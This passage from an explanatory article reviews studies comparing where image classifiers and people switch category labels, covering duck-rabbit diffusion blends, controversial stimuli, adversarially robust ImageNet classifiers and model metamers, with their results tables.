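A recognisable blend is evidence that a classifier and a person respond to the same features, but not that they switch labels at the same point.

### From duck to rabbit in small steps

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, measured the switching points directly. They used Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, and gave it a weighted mixture of the numerical codes for "a duck" and "a rabbit". They made 300 pictures in which the rabbit's weight, α, ran from 0.3 to 0.7, and asked people which of the two animals each picture showed. They then fitted the answers with the curve

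P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(α − α₀)])

where α₀ is the weight at which the answers split evenly and β measures how sharply they change around that point. They fitted the same curve to eight ordinary ImageNet classifiers, using only each classifier's probabilities for ducks and rabbits.

People switched their answers close to the midpoint of the mixture, while the classifiers generally switched to "rabbit" at a lower rabbit weight. A second series, from elephant to rabbit, showed a similar but smaller difference, except that AlexNet favoured the elephant. The classifiers' answers also tended to change more sharply than people's.

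A picture made from an equal mixture of two text codes need not look halfway between the two animals, so the midpoint means little. People and classifiers judged the same pictures, so the gap between them does not depend on the midpoint. But each series follows only one route between two classes, and these classifiers were not trained to be robust.

### Pictures that make classifiers disagree

Ordinary test images rarely reveal such differences. Two networks that each label 99% of a test set correctly can disagree on at most 2% of it, yet their boundaries may be very different away from those images.

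Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore searched for pictures that two classifiers confidently label differently. For a picture that model A should call a 7 and model B a 3, they maximised the smallest of four numbers:

min { p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

If model A gives 95% to "7" and 2% to "3", while model B gives 80% to "3" and 10% to "7", the image's score is 0.80, the smallest of 0.95, 1 − 0.02, 0.80 and 1 − 0.10. Golan and colleagues counted an image as controversial if it scored at least 0.75. Each model scored every digit separately, so its probabilities did not have to add up to 1.

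Whatever people answer, at least one of the two models is wrong. Kriegeskorte points out in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* that both may be wrong if the picture doesn't look like anything to people. This test also avoids a weakness of ordinary robustness tests, which assume that an altered picture keeps its original class. The search for a controversial picture needs no correct label, because people judge the picture afterwards.

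When Golan and colleagues altered a real digit to make two ordinary networks disagree about it, the result still looked like that digit, because almost any image has others close to it on which such networks disagree. They therefore started from random noise in the main experiments, so that any recognisable shape had to come from the models.

### Digits and small photographs

The MNIST experiment compared nine classifiers, including ordinary networks, two adversarially trained networks, a capsule network that labelled digits by how well it could redraw them, and two generative classifiers. One generative classifier, ABS, scores each digit by how closely that digit's decoder can reproduce the picture. The other, a kernel density estimator, scores each digit by how close the picture is to all the stored training pictures of that digit.

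Pairs of ordinary networks produced pictures that the researchers found meaningless. When they paired an ordinary network with a generative classifier, the picture was almost always a readable digit matching the generative classifier's label. The model that was harder to fool determined nearly all the visible content, probably because a little speckle is enough to change an ordinary network's label, whereas ABS gives a high score only to images close to a digit its decoders can generate.

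Thirty people then viewed 720 controversial pictures and 100 ordinary test digits and rated, from 0 to 100%, how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. They could rate several digits highly, such as both a 3 and a 7, or none at all, which a forced choice wouldn't allow. Golan and colleagues summarised the ratings by their correlation with each model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match, so the results don't show how often people saw two digits at once.

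Sixty people rated small photographs from CIFAR-10 in the same way. ABS does not work well on photographs, so the researchers used a hybrid called the joint energy model, which is trained both to label images correctly and to assign a high likelihood to realistic ones.

| Dataset and classifier | Correlation on controversial pictures | Correlation on ordinary test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary network (small VGG) | 0.434 | 0.919 |
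| MNIST, adversarially trained, L-infinity | 0.459 | 0.890 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained, L2 | 0.565 | 0.887 |
| MNIST, capsule network judged by redrawing | 0.566 | 0.912 |
| MNIST, kernel density estimator | 0.621 | 0.675 |
| MNIST, ABS | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network (Wide-ResNet) | 0.162 | 0.795 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, L2 | 0.337 | 0.622 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, L-infinity | 0.340 | 0.696 |
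| CIFAR-10, kernel density estimator | 0.080 | 0.133 |
| CIFAR-10, joint energy model | 0.351 | 0.827 |

ABS predicted people's ratings of the controversial digits best, but it predicted their ratings of real digits less well than every ordinary network. It labels 99% of real digits correctly, so its lower correlation there must come mostly from its confidence levels. It leads overall only when controversial digits make up the great majority of the pictures. On CIFAR-10, the joint energy model led over a much wider range of mixes. It has the same architecture as the ordinary Wide-ResNet, so its advantage comes from how it was trained and how it processes the input. On the controversial photographs alone, however, it was not significantly better than the adversarially trained networks.

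Golan and colleagues tested other explanations for the success of ABS. ABS has a separate network for each digit, but ten separate ordinary networks did not produce more readable pictures. Classifiers built on features that a network had learned from ImageNet did not either.

No model predicted a participant's ratings as well as the average of the other participants did. The CIFAR-10 instructions may also have encouraged people to report faint resemblances. They said every picture contained hints of at least one class, told people to rate such hints at 25% or higher, and offered a bonus for detecting hard-to-recognise objects.

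### Robust ImageNet classifiers against each other

Robust classifiers are not easily fooled by speckle, so comparing two of them gives more information about where their boundaries lie. But Golan and colleagues' search through pixel space often produced pictures in which people could not recognise any object. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Golan and three other researchers dealt with this problem by searching the pictures an image generator can make.

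They paired four ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). All four were adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. Under AutoAttack at that budget, their accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

The generator, BigGAN, makes a picture from a list of random numbers and a mixture of classes. The search adjusted 128 of the random numbers and two weights that set the mixture, such as how much lion and how much race car. In each round, it tried 22 pictures and shifted towards those that got a high probability of "lion" from the first classifier and of "race car" from the second. It used only the classifiers' outputs, so masked gradients could not affect it. The researchers repeated this for six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes, keeping three pictures for each combination,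 1,008 in total.

Sixty people judged 168 pictures each, and every picture got ten answers. With no time limit, they chose between the two classes the classifiers had reported and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

| Classifier | Agreement with people on pictures aimed at it |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

The majority answer of the other nine people who saw a picture predicted a participant's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the pictures were not simply too ambiguous to classify. The four classifiers agreed with people only about as often as guessing would, even on pictures where all ten people gave the same answer (45.3% to 54.5%) or when people said they were certain (48.0% to 52.6%).

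On a finer measure, which also compared how confident people and classifiers were, the two convolutional networks matched people only weakly. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.148 and ResNet-101 scored 0.102 on a scale from −1 to 1. The scores of the two transformers were not clearly different from zero.

### How much of the 50% comes from the design?

For each picture, two classifiers give opposite answers, so each human answer agrees with exactly one of them. The two agreement rates for any pair therefore add up to 100%. Each classifier appears in the same number of pictures, so the average agreement rate over all four classifiers has to be 50%, however people answer.

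Under this design, one classifier can score much higher than the others. If only ResNet-101 matched people, it could score 86% while the other three averaged about 38%. The researchers confirmed this by generating artificial answers from one classifier's preferences, with as much random variation as people showed, and scoring all four classifiers against them. The classifier whose preferences produced the answers scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. No classifier came close to that against people's actual answers, so none of the four has boundaries like those of the average participant.

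However, the near-chance scores don't measure how far the classifiers' boundaries are from people's. Suppose two classifiers each matched people on 99% of possible pictures and never made mistakes on the same ones. A search for disagreements would find only pictures on which one of them was wrong, so each would score about 50%. The simulation shows what a perfect match would score, but a good, imperfect classifier could also score 50% when compared with an equally good one.

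The gap between classifiers and people is better measured with classifiers that played no part in making the picture. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures aimed at the other three. Another 17 robust ImageNet classifiers averaged 67.3%. Two participants who saw the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time, 14 percentage points above that average.

The higher scores make sense given how the search works. A single run could examine up to 22 × 500 = 11,000 pictures, and it favoured those that exploited a peculiarity of one of its two targets. A third classifier may not share that peculiarity, so it is more likely to agree with people. But the 17 other classifiers still agreed with participants less often than participants agreed with each other, so robust classifiers must also differ from people in ways that do not depend on being the target.

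Pairs of the 17 classifiers agreed with each other on 67.2% of the pictures, about as often as a classifier agreed with a person. Classifiers that were more accurate under attack did not agree with people more often. These figures apply to pictures chosen because robust classifiers disagreed about them, so agreement on ordinary photographs would be much higher. The four original classifiers were all trained with the same norm and budget, and the results may not hold for other norms or budgets.

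### Why robust networks can still steer perception

These results seem to conflict with Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, in which a robust network's perturbations often led people to choose the target class. A small calculation shows how both can be true.

Suppose that two features, u and v, distinguish cats from dogs, and that positive scores mean "cat". A classifier's score is u + 3v and a person's is 3u + v, so they weight the same features differently. An attacker who follows the classifier's gradient changes u by 1 and v by 3. This raises the classifier's score by 1 + 9 = 10 and the person's by 3 + 3 = 6, so the perturbation also moves the person's score towards "cat", but less strongly. Gaziv and colleagues likewise found that people needed a larger perturbation than a separate robust network did.

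A search for disagreement instead looks for a picture with u = 1 and v = −1. The classifier's score is then −2 and the person's is 2, so one answers "dog" and the other "cat". The steering experiment changes the features so that both scores rise, while the controversial picture combines them in a way that gives the two scores opposite signs.

The 2026 study gives the related explanation that adversarial training controls a classifier's labels only within a small distance of the training photographs. It does not directly determine where the boundaries between classes run further away, and the generator's pictures could lie outside those neighbourhoods. People still classify many such pictures consistently.

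Robust networks and people have other similarities that don't establish whether they divide images in the same place. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) measured how a network's internal activity changes from one video frame to the next. The activity followed a straighter path in adversarially trained object classifiers than in ordinary ones. Earlier work had found similar straightening in human perception. But two systems could both follow straight paths and still switch labels at different frames.

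### Different pictures, the same internal activity

A classifier can also differ from people by ignoring changes they consider important. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested this with model metamers, which are different inputs that produce nearly the same activity at some stage of a network.

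To make a metamer, researchers recorded the activity that a photograph produced at a chosen stage of the network. They then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until it produced almost the same activity. Later stages receive input only from earlier ones, so they also respond in the same way, and the network gives both images the same label. If the photograph shows a dog and the network discards only information that people also discard, people should recognise a dog in the metamer too.

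This reverses the usual adversarial example, in which people see the same object and the network's label changes. It also tests whether a classifier ignores changes that people notice, which a readable perturbation cannot show. In the earlier example with two digit templates, the classifier that used only the 100 informative pixels produced clean blends. But filling the other 684 pixels with random greys would not change its score, so it would still label the picture a "4", while a person would probably see static.

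Feather and colleagues asked people to sort metamers into 16 categories. For ten networks without adversarial training, people recognised most metamers from the early stages, but their accuracy fell close to chance for those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained to rely less on texture.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, though those from late stages were still harder to recognise than natural photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Adding a preference for smooth pictures to the search also made an ordinary network's metamers easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did.

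More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but one had much more recognisable metamers. That version added blurring before the steps that reduce the picture's resolution, which prevents fine detail from turning into false patterns.

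Recognition by other networks was a much better guide to whether people would recognise a metamer. Other networks usually could not recognise metamers from the late stages of an ordinary network, but people tended to recognise the ones that other networks labelled correctly. Feather and colleagues concluded that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network, and that adversarial training removes some of these differences. This fits the finding that robust classifiers did worst on pictures designed to target them specifically.

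Individual people may have peculiarities of the same kind. Nobody can search for them as directly as in a network, because that would require detailed access to a person's brain activity. Wei and colleagues came closest by making digits intended to divide particular pairs of people, but these divided the pairs only slightly more often than their other digits did. Feather and colleagues argue that a system that recognises objects need not have such peculiarities, since changes to training and design had already removed many of them from their networks.
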